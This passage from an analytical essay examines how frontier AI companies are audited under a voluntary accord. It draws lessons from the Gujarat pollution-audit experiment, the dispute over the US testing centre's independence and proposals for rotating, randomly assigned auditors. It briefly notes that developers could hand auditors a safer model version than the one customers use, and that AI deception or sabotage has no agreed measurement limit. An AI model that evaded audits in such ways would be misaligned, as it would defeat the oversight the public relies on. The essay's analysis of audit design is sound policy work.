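| Who receives the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The company's board committee |
| Who repeats the measurements | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody so far |

The accord's rules for appointing and paying auditors resemble those of the system that failed in Gujarat. The accord is weaker in one respect, because Gujarat's regulator at least received the reports and could close a plant that did not file one. Large AI companies may care more about their reputations than small textile factories do, and so may their auditors. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with only a few audit firms, but they cite recent American financial history as evidence that it is not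 enough without regulation.

The accord may also change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Some of the most detailed criticism has come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living*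 (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and strict entry requirements would bring such firms business and keep out cheaper rivals. The argument is still sound, because in Gujarat a proper audit cost far more than the usual price, so an honest firm could not compete. But even with better qualifications and disclosure, the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat already had rules about qualifications, yet qualified auditors filed false reports anyway.

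### The US government's testing centre

A government agency could choose the auditors or repeat some of their tests. The US Commerce Department has a small one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), that already assesses AI models, but its independence is now in dispute.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former government officials who say the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

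Critics worry that the administration could politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the centre might soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Defenders argue that a closer relationship with the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It also has no permanent director. One lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned a few months later.

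Both sides could be right, because more money and better access could make the centre more competent while political pressure makes it less willing to report what it finds. The evidence for the reporting arrangement is two anonymous accounts, and an informal reporting line to the White House would not necessarily change any result. The end of publication is the more serious problem, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's findings with anyone else's or notice if they start to change.

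The government's testing rules are secret too. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting the most advanced models before release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. If a model passes, the public will not be able to tell whether the test was demanding.

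### Building distrust into institutions

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust partly by institutionalizing distrust. Regular elections, independent courts and the separation of powers protect against incompetent or corrupt officials, so people can trust officials a little more.

The legal scholar Johann Laux applies this idea to the people who oversee AI. Some of them can change a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor who considers an AI system's diagnosis. Others, such as auditors, review the system from outside or correct decisions afterwards. People in either role may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions:

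- **Justification.** An institution that relies on human overseers should have evidence that they can do the job, ideally from experiments.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors should rotate, so that they do not grow dependent on one client.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people are harder to corrupt than one, and they may correct one another's mistakes.
- **Limited powers.** No oversight body should have a monopoly. Several bodies with similar technical ability should be able to check one another.
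- **Accountability.** People who suffer from a bad decision should be able to challenge it in court or through an appeal.
- **Transparency.** Outsiders should be able to see how the oversight works.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who frequently changes clients has less time to learn how each one's systems work, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of expertise. Groups can also make errors worse, for instance when members copy one another. A draft of the EU's AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux argues that there should be at least three if the aim is better judgment and not just protection against corruption, because two people are too few to average out their mistakes.

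Gujarat is a useful test of the second principle. The state already required plants to change auditors after three years, but each plant chose the next one, so an audit firm that wanted new clients still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Rotation is therefore likely to help much more when someone other than the client appoints the auditor.

Another problem is that the word "audit" can describe anything from a brief review to a thorough investigation. A 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, addresses this by defining four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels allowing readers more confidence in the findings. Level 1 would be the baseline for frontier AI in general, and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These labels would partly answer Desai's complaint, since two companies could no longer present very different audits as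 the same thing. The plan depends on rapid growth in the number of audit firms without a loss of quality, stronger incentives for developers to submit to audits, and technical progress that would make the highest levels possible.

Making any of this compulsory would probably require a law. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, at about the same time as a Republican and a Democrat in Congress drafted a Great American AI Act. But Trump opposed federal legislation as of late September, according to Duball, and the Speaker of the House said technological progress had made an earlier set of House proposals obsolete.

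American accounting offers a model for part of such a system. After a series of corporate scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the country's financial markets regulator recommended compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that clients did so in every audit market they knew of.

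### From smokestacks to AI models

An AI version of the Gujarat rules might assign auditors at random, have a separate team repeat some of their tests, and require every developer to pay into a fund. Several features of the original would be hard to reproduce.

The most important difference is in measurement. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure dust, and the engineering colleges could repeat the reading with the same kind of equipment. The problem was a lack of good faith, so better incentives could solve it. With AI auditors, competence is a problem too. Even two honest auditors may get very different results if they start from different material, as Slater and colleagues' AI auditors did. There is also no agreed limit for deception or sabotage comparable to the limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre.

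Under these conditions, paying auditors to match a second team's back-check could do harm. An auditor who found a dangerous behaviour that the second team missed would look inaccurate and lose her bonus. Auditors would learn to run the standard tests and stop there. Checking honesty and competence separately would be better. The second team could repeat the exact tests an auditor reported, on the same version of the model, to find out whether she ran them. Testing her on models with planted flaws could show how often she finds problems.

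The second team would also need access to the model that customers use, because a developer could give the auditor a version with stricter safeguards. Gujarat's plants could similarly switch on their filters for the day of an audit because they knew the auditors' schedule, whereas the back-checks came without warning.

The small number of AI companies and capable auditors is another difficulty. Gujarat had 473 plants in the experiment and 42 active audit firms in its first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it needed. Only six companies have signed the accord, and few firms can test their models thoroughly. If a second team repeated each company's audit with 20 percent probability, it would repeat none of them in about one year out of four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would avoid this.

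The bonus rule would need to change too. In Gujarat, half of the auditors received the top rate, even if all of them were inaccurate. The 27 firms in the scheme that year were very unlikely to agree to do poor work together, but three AI auditors might. A fixed standard of accuracy would remove this incentive to collude. Random assignment would also be less effective with three auditors, because each would soon be assigned the same developer again and might hope to sell it other services in the meantime. The rules could forbid such sales. For complicated clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year, so that auditors do not have to start again so often.

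With so few companies, nobody could test the new rules the way Duflo and colleagues did. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of six companies get the new rules, so even if those three all did better than the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers could learn more by randomizing individual tests or model releases instead of companies.

An honest audit report also needs to have consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, and the plants that reduced their pollution were those most likely to face such penalties. Under the accord, companies have promised that a board committee will review their compliance after a damning audit, but no outside authority has to act. A company can also decline to join, as Amazon and Microsoft have so far. In Gujarat, about 30 percent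 of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, though the law required one, and the new rules did not change that.

Somebody would still have to run the scheme. In Gujarat the researchers drew the lots and raised the money, and the regulator wanted accurate reports. If CAISSI took on both jobs in the United States, people who believe, rightly or not, that the White House influences the centre would not trust the results. A separate body with its own income might be more credible, and a random draw that anyone can verify would stop it from assigning a friendly auditor to a favoured company. But whoever compiled the list of eligible auditors could still leave out the strictest ones.
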